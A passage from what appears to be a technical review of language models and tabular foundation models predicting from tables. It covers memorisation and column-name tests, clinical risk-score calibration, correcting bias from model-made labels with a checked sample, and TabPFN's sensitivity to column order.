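| Personality | 27 | No, synthetic records from 2025 |

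The average drop was 19 points on the four tables that the models could not have memorised and 22 points on the other two. Memorised rows therefore cannot be the main reason why column names help. Qiu and colleagues are more cautious and note that masking alone cannot prove that a model has not memorised a table.

The size of the drop is hard to interpret because, with no examples and no names, a model can't know which class "Class 0" is. Even a perfect reasoner would have to guess. On the brain tumour data, which has two classes, three of the models scored between 33% and 35% after masking, so the opposite answers would have been right about two-thirds of the time. These models had probably found some pattern in the numbers, or favoured one class, and attached the wrong label to it. DeepSeek-V3's drop from 89% to 34% therefore combines lost knowledge with bad luck. If it had scored 50%,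 the expected result of a coin toss, the drop would have been 39 points instead of 55.

Even one or two labelled rows per class would remove this ambiguity. Column names usually help less as the number of examples grows, as happened with the newer models that Ma and colleagues tested. When Tabula-8B's developers replaced the column names with "X1", "X2" and so on, accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points with 16 examples but did not fall with 32.

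### Neutral names and misleading names

Researchers have often tested the value of names by shuffling them, so that the age column might carry the heading "income" and the income column "age". Sheem, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, show why this can mislead. If accuracy falls, the true names may have been helping, or the false ones may be doing harm. To separate the two effects, they add a version with neutral names. If $Q$ is a model's score under each condition, then

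$$\text{content sensitivity} = Q_{\text{true}} - Q_{\text{shuffled}}, \qquad \text{predictive utility} = Q_{\text{true}} - Q_{\text{neutral}}$$

Only the predictive utility measures how much informative names help. The two quantities differ by $Q_{\text{neutral}} - Q_{\text{shuffled}}$, which is the harm done by false names.

Sheem and colleagues applied this to TabLLM, whose developers had published a test with shuffled names. The scores are AUROC, which for two classes is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 means guessing). The model had no labelled rows from the table:

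| Data | True minus shuffled | True minus neutral | Neutral minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tables | +0.112 | +0.088 | +0.024 |
| Credit-g (loan applicants) | +0.066 | −0.003 | +0.069 |
| Bank (marketing calls) | −0.032 | +0.089 | −0.121 |

On average, most of the difference came from a real benefit of the true names. For Credit-g, the true names gave no benefit, and the whole drop came from the false names. For Bank, the true names beat neutral ones by 0.089, but the shuffled names did slightly better still, so an analyst who relied on shuffling would have wrongly concluded that the names were worthless.

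The researchers then repeated the comparison with 24 sets of neutral names. The average benefit of the true names was positive with every set. For four of the nine tables, the estimated benefit was positive with some sets and negative with others, but the change of sign was statistically clear in only one table. The choice of set should not matter, because none of the sets has any meaning. Yet at least 79% of the variation between sets remained after the researchers allowed for the limited number of test rows, so most of it came from the model's sensitivity to arbitrary wording.

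This problem affects published work. Sheem and colleagues examined 25 comparisons in nine studies that altered or removed names or similar information. In 18 of them, the original researchers claimed that the information improved prediction, but only one of these comparisons clearly isolated its benefit. Eleven did not, and six were described too vaguely to tell. The two raters initially agreed poorly on one criterion and replaced it with six specific checks, so the exact counts are debatable.

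### Reading a drop after renaming

Suppose a model predicts diabetes well from columns called "glucose" and "BMI", and badly after an analyst renames them. The model may have lost useful knowledge, since "X1" gives no hint that high values are a bad sign. It may have lost its access to memorised answers, because it no longer recognises the table. Or its predictions may be unstable and change with any rewording, as they did when Liu and colleagues renamed "X0" to "First_Variable" in synthetic data, where there was neither knowledge nor memory to lose. The explanations call for different responses, and one drop in accuracy cannot separate them. A few further comparisons can:

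| Comparison | If knowledge explains the drop | If memory explains it | If instability explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names against new names with the same meaning | Little change | Worse on old public tables only | Answers change on any table |
| True names against neutral names, on data newer than the model | Neutral names do worse | Little change | Answers change, for better or worse |
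| One set of neutral names against another | Little change | Little change | Answers change about as much as with the original renaming |

An analyst can separate a model's knowledge from its memory of a table by rewording the column names without changing their meaning. "Body mass index" contains the same information as "BMI", but the row no longer matches the text of the public file. Slightly altering the digits has a similar effect. After such changes, GPT-4's accuracy on the Titanic table fell from 96% to 80%, probably because the model could no longer rely on memory. It fell further to 65% when the names were also removed. On the 2022 income table, the first step lowered accuracy by 1 point and the second by 20, which fits a loss of knowledge. However, the second step also removed the original scale of the numbers, which is itself informative, since an age of 42 means more than a standardised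 value of 0.3. A test that changed only the names would avoid this problem.

Testing on data newer than the model separates knowledge from memory even more directly, provided the data really are newer. For predictions, Bordt and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 with training data up to December 2023, after some of the "new" tables had become available. The recitation tests gave no sign that the model had memorised these tables, but those tests can miss contamination. It is safer to use a company's own unpublished records, collected after the model's training ended.

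The analyst needs several sets of neutral names to tell knowledge from instability. If the model does better with the true names than with every neutral set, and by a similar margin each time, the true names are informative. If results differ as much among the neutral sets as between those sets and the true names, the drop is not evidence that the true names were informative. Memory and instability are also easy to separate, because an unstable model changes its answers on new tables too, while a model that relies on memory has no memorised data to lose on those tables. Several causes can be present at once, and then the comparisons show only roughly how much each contributes.

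Misleading column names can instead test whether the model relies on names so heavily that it overrides the data. If swapping the names "income" and "age" sharply reduces accuracy even when the model has plenty of example rows, a mislabelled column in a real spreadsheet could cause serious errors.

### Background knowledge when examples are few

Background knowledge gives a language model a legitimate advantage when rows are scarce, and Qiu and colleagues used it without letting the model make the predictions. They gave a model the column names and a task description, but no rows, and asked for simple rules such as "glucose below 140". A conventional procedure then used a few labelled rows to arrange the rules into a decision tree, and the language model reviewed the tree's final answers. With two examples per class, this method averaged 75% accuracy over eight tables, compared with 68% for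 logistic regression and 59% for XGBoost.

The lead shrank as the number of examples grew. With three labelled rows in total, the method scored 76% on Nursery, a table of nursery school applications, while logistic regression scored 51%. With 48 rows, logistic regression was slightly ahead, at 86% to 84%. Sheem and colleagues observed the same trend for TabLLM, where the benefit of true names over neutral ones fell from 0.088 with no labelled rows to 0.007 with 512. The benefit fell for all 24 sets of neutral names.

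Contamination may explain part of the lead. The eight tables include Iris and the diabetes table, and a model could have learned suitable thresholds from tutorials about them. Contamination is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, given the results on newer tables. When Qiu and colleagues asked the four models to tell introverts from extroverts in synthetic personality records, all of them reached at least 93% without being given any examples.

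The advantage also depends on whether the model knows anything useful about the subject. On the table about rice growing, accuracy was only 33% to 40% with the column names and 31% to 38% without them. Bordt and colleagues found a similar result with Spaceship Titanic, a table about an invented disaster with invented column names. It was the only table in their experiment where removing the names did not significantly reduce accuracy, presumably because the models knew nothing about the event.

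## Applied studies: medical risk scores and research conclusions

Language models have extensive background knowledge about medicine, which could help them analyze hospital records. To act on a risk score, though, a hospital needs more than a correct guess about which of two patients is sicker. Researchers face a similar problem when they use predictions in a later analysis, because errors that look harmless in individual rows can change the conclusion.

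### Similar rankings, different decisions

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to estimate the probability that each of 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain would die in hospital. Eighty-six did. Each record had 18 columns of admission data, such as pupil size and muscle strength. The researchers used GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website in March 2026 and tried four prompts: one without examples, one with example patients, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with both additions. They compared ChatGPT with an XGBoost model they had already trained on 1,016 other patients from the same three hospitals.

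A *decision threshold*, or cut-off, turns a probability into an action, such as closer monitoring for everyone above 0.5. Among patients who died, *sensitivity* is the share who scored above the cut-off. Among survivors, *specificity* is the share who scored below it. The last column gives the cut-off that balances sensitivity and specificity.

| Method | AUROC | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Specificity at 0.5 | Balanced cut-off |
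|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.874 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| ChatGPT, examples | 0.861 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| ChatGPT, reasoning | 0.868 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| ChatGPT, examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank patients, varied by 0.013 across the four prompts, well within the margin of error. At a cut-off of 0.5, specificity ranged from 0.38 to 0.67, so the scores wrongly flagged about 216 of the 349 survivors under one prompt and about 115 under another.

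Both results are possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to every score leaves it unchanged. Suppose one prompt gives three patients scores of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60, and another gives them 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85. The order is the same, but a cut-off of 0.5 selects one patient under the first prompt and all three under the second.

Such a shift seems to explain most of the difference. With its own balanced cut-off, every prompt had a sensitivity and a specificity between 0.74 and 0.76, compared with 0.83 on both for XGBoost. The prompts had similar AUROCs but may still have ranked patients differently, because two prompts can misplace different patients and have the same AUROC. Comparing each patient's four scores would settle this, but the paper gives only totals.

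A hospital can't simply move the cut-off to 0.86 and carry on, because the cut-off should come from the consequences of acting. If $B$ is the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise die and $H$ is the harm of treating one who would have survived anyway, treatment is worthwhile when

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If the benefit is four times the harm, the cut-off is 0.2. This reasoning only works if the scores are calibrated, so that about 20 in 100 patients with a score of 0.2 die.

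Kuo and colleagues did not analyse calibration, but their figures are enough to show that ChatGPT's probabilities were poorly calibrated, so they are too cautious in warning against treating their results as direct evidence of this. The probabilities were too high under all four prompts. With example patients in the prompt, ChatGPT gave about 301 patients a probability of at least 0.5. If those probabilities had been right, at least 150 or so of these patients should have died, but only 85 did. Even with the prompt that had the highest specificity, about 192 patients scored at least 0.5, and 77 of them died instead of the expected 96 or more.

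An analyst can use patients whose outcomes are known to correct inflated scores. Kuo and colleagues chose the balanced cut-offs using the test patients' outcomes, which makes the results at those cut-offs look slightly better than they would on new patients. A hospital would need a separate set of past cases to make this correction, and would have to repeat it whenever the prompt or the model changed. If it has hundreds of such cases, it can also train XGBoost on them.

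The researchers ran each prompt only once, so they didn't measure how much the scores vary between identical runs, and some of the differences between prompts may be due to that variation. All the example patients had died, which could by itself have raised the scores and produced the specificity of 0.38. The examples can't explain every difference, though, because the two prompts without examples differed by about 31 wrongly flagged survivors. ChatGPT scored all 435 patients in a single batch, so a patient's score may depend on which other patients were in the list.

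The website did not show the exact version of the model either, so nobody can replicate the experiment precisely. The paper rules out fine-tuning and outside retrieval but does not mention whether ChatGPT ran code. If ChatGPT wrote a scoring formula and ran it as a script, the results reflect that formula rather than direct prediction by the model.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT to rank the 18 columns by importance and compared its rankings with the columns' influence on XGBoost. The correlations were only 0.32 to 0.47. For example, ChatGPT ranked the patient's movement response (part of a standard coma scale) high, while XGBoost hardly used it. ChatGPT could still be medically right, because the parts of the coma scale overlap and a tree-based model can rely on one and ignore another. ChatGPT's stated ranking may also not reflect how it produced its scores.

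### Few past cases or many

Earlier models did far worse on hospital records. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two questions: whether a patient at Vanderbilt University's hospital would go home within 24 hours, and whether an emergency patient in Boston would move to intensive care within 24 hours. The Boston records came from MIMIC-IV, a large research database that several of the studies below also use. Besides AUROC, the researchers reported the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if not):

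$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

| Method | Discharge: AUROC | Discharge: Brier | Intensive care: AUROC | Intensive care: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.537 | 0.384 | 0.517 | 0.060 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.251 | 0.602 | 0.219 |
| GPT-4 with five similar cases | 0.638 | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.152 |
| Boosted trees | 0.847 | 0.134 | 0.894 | 0.042 |

GPT-4's probabilities of discharge were about as useful as predicting 0.5 for every patient, which always gives a Brier score of 0.25. GPT-3.5's ranking of patients for intensive care was close to random, and its low Brier score of 0.060 probably reflects how few patients moved there. If 5% of patients move to intensive care, predicting zero for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.05 but identifies none of them. In the intensive-care study, by contrast, ChatGPT ranked patients fairly well but gave poor probabilities,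 so a risk score needs a check of both.

Language models compare better when the alternative has little data. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ClinicRealm*, tested 15 language models and 11 conventional ones on MIMIC-IV and other records. For deaths in hospital, using only the structured columns, the AUROCs included:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, improved prompt with in-context learning | 0.86 |
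| Best conventional model, trained on ten cases | 0.80 |
| Best conventional model, fully trained | 0.94 |

This fits the results on scarce data in earlier sections, but the lead over the ten-case model is uncertain because only 17 of the 200 test patients died. With so few deaths, an AUROC of 0.86 has a standard error of about 0.06 by the usual formula, which is as large as the lead. On a second set of records, from COVID-19 patients in Wuhan, a conventional model trained on ten cases reached 0.99, which left almost no room for a language model to improve on it.

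The task was also easier than it sounds, because the models received data from the whole hospital stay and made their predictions at discharge, when the outcome was already known. ChatGPT's 0.87 for patients with brain bleeding came from admission data, so the two figures do not measure the same ability.

The language models did better with written notes. Using notes from the first 24 hours, DeepSeek-R1 predicted deaths with an AUROC of 0.91, slightly above the 0.88 of a smaller language model that the researchers had trained for the task. But adding a table to notes can make predictions worse. GPT-5's AUROC was 0.98 with discharge summaries alone and 0.92 with the structured columns added. Discharge summaries are written after the outcome, so the 0.98 does not measure forecasting ability. The drop still suggests that GPT-5 gave too much weight to the less useful structured columns.

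In a sample of the models' reasoning, clinicians reviewed 60 false alarms and only one missed case. That imbalance would fit the inflated risks in the ChatGPT study, although it may partly reflect how the researchers drew the sample. In 17 of the false alarms, the reviewers found that the model had used incorrect facts about the patient. One missed case is too few to support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that missed cases typically come from flawed logic.

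### Record format and column order

In *REACT-LLM*, Wang, You and colleagues (2025) wrote the same patient records in five formats and averaged the results over seven outcomes, including death, sepsis and kidney injury. No format was best for every model. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with comma-separated rows. The open model Qwen3-235B did best with JSON, scoring up to 0.064 higher than with comma-separated rows, and Gemini 2 Flash did best with flowing prose, which raised its AUROC by 0.051. The researchers suspect that each model does best with the kind of text that was most common in its training data, but they did not test this.

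The best format for one model may therefore be a poor one for its replacement. Even with the best format, the language models would not have matched conventional methods. Those methods, run with default settings and trained on data from 6,600 patients, beat all 15 language models on nearly every measure, typically by 10% to 20%.

Some evidence suggests that language models are less sensitive to column order than conventional models. In *Toward Better EHR Reasoning in LLMs*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025) shuffled the columns of each MIMIC-IV test record before predicting death. The performance of ConCare, a conventional neural network for patient records, dropped sharply. A small language model they had trained for the task held up well, even when they shuffled every column.

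This test differs from the reordering in earlier sections. ConCare identifies a column by its position, so shuffling the columns in only the test records can put a temperature where blood pressure should be. Linear regression would fail in the same way. A language model receives each value with its name, so it can still identify the values. This helps when hospitals send columns in different orders, but a short script that matches columns by name gives a conventional model the same protection.

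### What patient records add to synthetic tests

Tests on patient records can reveal when a model's background knowledge misleads it, which tests on random numbers cannot. On one of their two databases, Wang, You and colleagues tested predictions of which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.73. The 15 language models scored between 0.43 and 0.52, and 13 of them were below 0.5, which means they tended to rank patients in the wrong order.

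The definition of the outcome may explain this. A patient counted as readmitted only if another admission followed, and 27% of the patients in this database died in hospital. If those patients stayed in the test data, many of the sickest could not return, whereas general medical knowledge would lead one to expect sicker patients to return more often. A method trained on the patient records can learn this pattern without anyone noticing. In ClinicRealm, where a death within 30 days of discharge counted as a readmission, GPT-5 scored 0.66.

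Applied studies also express errors as numbers of patients. A 29-point change in specificity means a hospital would flag about 100 more or fewer people, which is easier to judge than a change in mean absolute error on random numbers.

The synthetic experiments are better at finding causes. Kuo and colleagues changed the information in the prompt when they added examples, so the scores could legitimately have changed too. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only how the information was presented. They also knew the lowest possible error. Nobody knows it for predicting deaths in intensive care, so an AUROC of 0.87 could be far from the limit or close to it.

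### How errors enter a later analysis

A researcher without death records might estimate mortality by counting the patients ChatGPT gave a probability of death above 0.5. With no examples in the prompt, the estimate would be 54%, when the true rate was 20%. An error that large is fairly easy to spot, but errors in a comparison between groups can be much harder to see.

Suppose a language model reads the listings of two estate agencies and records whether each kitchen is new. The model makes mistakes on 10% of the listings at both agencies, but the mistakes differ:

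| Share of listings | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly new kitchen | 40% | 40% |
| Old kitchen, labelled new | 8% | 4% |
| New kitchen, labelled old | 2% | 6% |
| Labelled new | 46% | 38% |

The labels are 90% accurate at both agencies, yet they create an 8-point difference that doesn't exist. Perhaps agency A writes more enthusiastic descriptions.

Ludwig and colleagues give the general rule. Let $V$ be the true label, $\hat{V}$ the model's label and $\Delta = \hat{V} - V$ its error. If the researcher regresses the label on some other column $W$, then

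$$\beta_{\text{model labels}} = \beta_{\text{true labels}} + \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient from regressing the error $\Delta$ on $W$. In the example, $W$ is the agency, the true coefficient is 0 and $\lambda$ is 8 points. Overall accuracy doesn't determine this bias. What matters is whether the errors are related to the column under study.

When the label is an input to the regression instead of its target, even random errors cause bias. Suppose half of all homes have new kitchens, a new kitchen adds $10,000 to the price, and the model labels 90% of each kind correctly. Then 90% of the homes labelled as having new kitchens have them, and so do 10% of the homes labelled as having old ones, so the average price gap between the two groups is 80% of $10,000, or $8,000. If the errors are also related to price, for instance because expensive homes have flattering descriptions, the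 estimate can be too high instead.

Predicted numbers cause the same problem as predicted labels. If a model fills in missing house prices without using the number of bedrooms, a later regression on those prices will describe how the model predicts prices, not what buyers pay. Adding more predicted prices makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) concludes that using predictions as if they were real outcomes gives valid results only under unrealistic conditions, such as when the prediction model is exactly the true regression function. In its simulations, a well-known earlier correction also failed, even when the training data came from the same population as the data under study.

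### How often conclusions change

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this leads researchers to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 language models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. Each hypothesis was tested once with human labels and again with each set of model labels.

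The researchers treated the result from human labels as correct and counted three kinds of error. A *false effect* is a significant difference that the human labels do not show. A *missed effect* is a significant difference that only the human labels show. A *reversed effect* is significant in both analyses but in opposite directions. The overall risk is half the sum of the three rates, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a true effect.

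| Source of labels | False effects | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

Labels assigned at random (bottom row) rarely produce a false effect, because random errors affect both groups equally. GPT-4o produced false effects more than three times as often, so many of its errors must have been related to the groups, as in the kitchen example. Even a model that scored 93% on F1, a measure of labelling accuracy, led to the wrong conclusion half the time in one task. Wrong conclusions were also no less likely on tasks where human labellers agreed with each other.

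Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the result counts as a false effect, although the two analyses hardly differ. Errors were most common near the 0.05 line, where false effects reached almost 70%, but they remained common far from it, so borderline cases explain only some of them. The measured error rates may understate the problem in practice, because the researchers removed texts on which human labellers disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones.

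Researchers can also easily cheat by choosing the model and prompt that give the result they want. For 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant effect. For 68% of the true effects, at least one combination reversed the direction. This isn't surprising with around 100 combinations to choose from, but a reader who sees only the chosen combination can't detect the cheating.

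Baumann and colleagues found that prompt design explained less than 1% of the variation they could account for. This is weak evidence that prompts hardly matter, because their statistical model accounted for only 15% of all the variation and recorded only whether a prompt was detailed and whether it included examples. It did not measure the effect of rewording.

The models in this experiment are now old, but slightly newer ones show the same problem. Ludwig and colleagues used five models, including GPT-5-mini, with nine prompts each to label financial headlines as good or bad news, then related the labels to share prices. The coefficients differed in size, statistical significance and even sign.

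### Two conditions for valid results

Ludwig and colleagues set one condition for prediction and another for estimation. For prediction, there must be no *training leakage*, the economists' term for contamination. Their definition is more exact than a ban on any overlap. For each text, it uses the quantity

$$\frac{P(\text{text's training status} \mid \text{text is in the researcher's sample})}{P(\text{text's training status})} - 1$$

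where training status means whether or not the text was in the model's training data. This shows how much the researcher's choice of a text reveals about the model's exposure to it. The condition holds if the quantity is zero, or at least unrelated to how well the model predicts.

As with tables, data that are newer than the model or were never public meet the condition. A random sample from a fixed archive also meets it, even if the model has memorised part of the archive, because the sample contains memorised and new texts in the same proportions as the whole. But the result then applies only to that archive and not to next year's documents, which the model cannot have memorised.

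Accuracy still needs to be compared with a simple baseline. GPT-4o predicted from short descriptions whether bills would pass the House of Representatives, and it was right 91.2% of the time. Only 7.4% of the bills passed, so predicting failure every time would have been right 92.6% of the time. Ludwig and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's accuracy to leakage, and the model had certainly seen some of the bills before, since it completed 344 of 10,000 descriptions word for word. But its accuracy is not evidence that this memory improved its predictions.

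For estimation, the condition is a *validation sample*: a random subset of cases that people measure carefully by hand. The researcher uses it to estimate $\lambda$, the part of the coefficient that comes from labelling errors, and subtracts it. This takes two ordinary regressions, one of the model's labels on $W$ in the main data and one of the errors on $W$ in the checked sample. (The paper's displayed formula has a plus sign, but its text and its own result for the bias require subtraction.)

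### Correction with a checked sample

The same idea works for averages and many other quantities. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method that gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. For an average, with $N$ unchecked cases and $n$ checked ones, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)$$

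The first term is the average prediction $f$ over the unchecked cases. The second is the average gap between the truth $y_i$ and the prediction in the checked cases, and it corrects the first.

Suppose agency A has 10,000 unchecked listings, and the model labels 46% of the kitchens as new. A researcher reads another 400 randomly chosen listings and finds 32 old kitchens labelled new and 8 new ones labelled old. The correction is (8 − 32)/400, or −6 percentage points, so the estimate becomes 40%.

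The uncertainty comes from both terms:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y - f)}{n}}$$

Here it is about 1.6 points. The three possible estimates, with 95% margins of error, are:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Model labels, uncorrected | 46% ± 1.0 |
| 400 checked listings alone | 40% ± 4.8 |
| Model labels with correction | 40% ± 3.2 |

The uncorrected estimate is the most precise, but it is the only one that is wrong. The corrected estimate is as precise as one based on about 900 listings read by hand. This gain depends on accurate labels, because frequent errors make the correction noisy. If the model mislabelled more than about 24% of the listings, the researcher would do better to use only the 400 checked listings.

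That may explain why Baumann and colleagues are less enthusiastic about correction than Ludwig and colleagues, who say it may have no downside. Across the 37 tasks, mixing human and model labels without a correction gave false effects in 30% to 38% of cases. One corrected method reduced this to the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But corrected methods also missed real effects much more often, by up to 60 percentage points. Using human labels alone gave false effects in about 10% of cases with 100 labels. With 1,000 labels, it had the lowest overall risk of any approach, about 20%.

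These averages include tasks on which the models labelled poorly, where the formula predicts little or no gain from their labels. The uncorrected mixture also missed fewer real effects partly because it produced significant differences too readily, whether or not they existed. The 20% comes from testing a hypothesis on 1,000 texts instead of the full data set, not from wrong labels, since Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as correct. This suggests that part of the 31% for GPT-4o is no cause for alarm either.

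A researcher can choose between the two approaches by using the checked sample to compare the width of the corrected interval with the width of the interval from checked cases alone. Correction also makes the choice of prompt less important. Every corrected estimate measures the same true quantity, so a worse prompt should mainly widen the interval. Someone who tries 100 prompts and reports the most striking result can still mislead readers, because corrected estimates also vary by chance. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the models and prompts before the analysis and reporting the results from all of them.

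## Alternatives: models built for tables, and code written by a language model

A checked sample can correct an average or a regression coefficient, but it can't show a bank which individual predictions are wrong. An analyst who needs reliable predictions for each row can leave the general-purpose language model out of the prediction step, either by using a *tabular foundation model*, which researchers train specifically to predict from tables, or by having a language model write a script that fits a conventional model.

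### How a tabular foundation model works

TabPFN, the best-known example, learned from artificial tables. To make one, a program creates a random network in which each variable is a random function of a few others. It generates rows from the network, uses some variables as columns and one as the target, and hides the target in some of the rows. The model, a transformer, receives the complete rows and predicts the hidden values. The developers fix the weights after training the model on millions of such tables.

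*Seldon TFM family*, a report by the company Neuralk-AI on three models of this kind, sets out the theory (*Seldon TFM family* (2026) uses slightly different symbols). Let $\phi$ be a rule that might have produced the table, $D$ the example rows and $x$ a new row. The ideal prediction is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi$$

This integral averages the predictions of all possible rules, giving more weight to those that fit the example rows. Nobody can compute it for a realistic range of rules, but a network can learn to approximate it. The training penalty for each hidden value is $-\log q(y \mid x, D)$, where $q$ is the probability the network gave to the right answer. The average penalty is lowest when $q$ equals the integral. The artificial tables therefore act as the Bayesian prior, and the model works better on a real table the more that table resembles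 the artificial ones.

An analyst would price the fifth Portland house by giving TabPFN the four houses with known prices and the new one's area and number of bedrooms. The model returns a price without further training. The data go in as numbers, so there is no text format to vary. TabPFN doesn't take column names either, so renaming a column can't affect it, but it also can't use background knowledge about houses.

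TabPFN gives each cell of the table its own vector. It updates that vector in steps that alternate between using the other cells in the row and using the cells in the column. There is no causal mask between the example rows, so each can use information from all the others. In Seldon, the new rows use information from the examples but not from each other, so a prediction doesn't depend on which other rows the analyst asks about.

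These models also compute a numeric prediction directly instead of writing it one token at a time. The model in *LimiX-2* (2026), a report by Stable AI and Tsinghua University, divides the target's range into 5,000 bins, assigns each a probability, and averages the bin centres, weighted by probability. A small change in these probabilities moves the prediction only slightly, whereas a small change in a language model's token probabilities could make it print 0.41 instead of 0.19.

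### How much presentation still matters

Liu and colleagues repeated three of their changes on TabPFN, using 100 simulated data sets. The averages for exponential inputs were:

| | 10 rows | 20 rows | 500 rows | 4,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1.050 | 0.704 | 0.104 | 0.088 |
| Change from column order | 2.83% | 3.04% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Change from rounding | 1.16% | 1.64% | 0.58% | 0.22% |
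| Change from row order | 0.76% | 1.36% | 0.46% | 0.20% |

Unlike GPT-4o mini, TabPFN made good use of extra examples. With 500 rows, its error was 0.10, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4o mini. With 20 rows, its error was much higher than that of linear regression, which would be roughly 0.12 on the version with normal inputs. Linear regression assumes a straight-line rule, while TabPFN has to allow for the other kinds of rule in its training tables.

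Average sensitivity ranged from 0.20% to 3.04%. Liu and colleagues consider the size of these figures irrelevant. They compare TabPFN to a calculator that gives a different sum when the same numbers are entered in a different order, which hardly anyone would trust, however small the difference. In their view, a competent method should show no change beyond the randomness of its own fitting procedure.

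The calculator comparison is too strict in one respect, because a prediction from 20 rows is an estimate, whereas a sum has an exact answer. These predictions miss by 0.70 on average, and shuffling the columns changes that average by about 0.02. Stating such changes as a percentage of the error also makes accurate methods look more sensitive to reordering. With 4,000 rows, shuffling the columns changed TabPFN's average error by 0.0007. Reordering the rows changed a random forest's error by the same amount, but the forest's error was over five times as large as TabPFN's, so the change was only 0.15% of it.

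The researchers also measured randomness differently for the two methods. They changed the random forest's seed, which changed its error by 0.14%, but they reran TabPFN with nothing changed and got identical predictions. TabPFN also makes random choices, such as the column orders it averages over, so changing its seed would have given a noise floor that could be compared with the random forest's.

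Yet individual predictions can change a lot even when average error barely changes. *TRL-Bench* (2026) compared the vectors that various models compute for each row before and after shuffling, and described TabPFN's as "almost ideal". But similar vectors can still lead to different answers in borderline cases. A small change seems tolerable if the analyst has measured it row by row on the table in question and found it well below the model's ordinary error.

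### Which designs are exactly invariant

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, traced the remaining sensitivity to particular parts of TabPFNv2 (the version that Liu and colleagues tested), two versions of TabICL, and Mitra. Row order does not affect these models, except through a signature that TabPFNv2 attaches to each row, which users can switch off without loss. If the signature depends on a row's exact digits, it might also explain why rounding at the tenth decimal affected TabPFN at all.

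Column order is different:

| Model | How it tells columns apart | Invariant as released? | After removing position information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitra | No position information | Yes, for any order | Not needed |
| TabPFNv2 | Pairs of columns, plus a position code for each pair | No | Invariant if the pairs stay together; accuracy unchanged |
| TabICLv2 | Rotation by position, plus groups of columns | No | Invariant if columns move round in a circle; accuracy unchanged |
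| TabICLv1 | Rotation by position | No | Invariant for any order; accuracy falls about 15 points |

Reordering rows or columns changed Mitra's predicted probabilities by no more than 0.3% on average, which the researchers attribute to rounding in the arithmetic. In the unedited versions of the other models, column order changed accuracy by up to 8 percentage points on a single data set.

The edits to TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 are simple and do not reduce accuracy, but they achieve less than the paper's summary suggests. Of the 3,628,800 orders of ten columns, only 3,840 keep five fixed pairs together, and only ten are circular shifts. The edits give no exact guarantee for any other order.

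Developers include position information to help models tell apart columns with similar values. Suppose a table records the weights on the two sides of a scale, and the target is the side that goes down. A row with 2 on the left and 5 on the right has the opposite outcome to a row with 5 on the left and 2 on the right. If the two columns contain the same values equally often, a model that treats each row as an unordered set can't tell these rows apart. Mitra avoids this problem, probably because it uses the target from the first layer and so can distinguish columns by how they relate to it. TabICLv1 brings in the target later, but when the researchers retrained it from scratch without position information, its accuracy fell only from 82.9% to 82.1%.

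Relabelling the classes can also change any of these models' predictions. Biloš and colleagues fixed this by asking a yes-or-no question for each class and comparing the answers. Accuracy didn't change, but a table with ten classes needs ten runs.

Exact invariance to column order is still rare among the newest models. Seldon uses position information within rows and averages several passes with the columns in different orders. LimiX-2 gives each column an identity code instead. Its developers note that the order doesn't matter if the codes move with the columns. But the model appears to assign codes by column number, so rearranging a spreadsheet's columns would change their codes.

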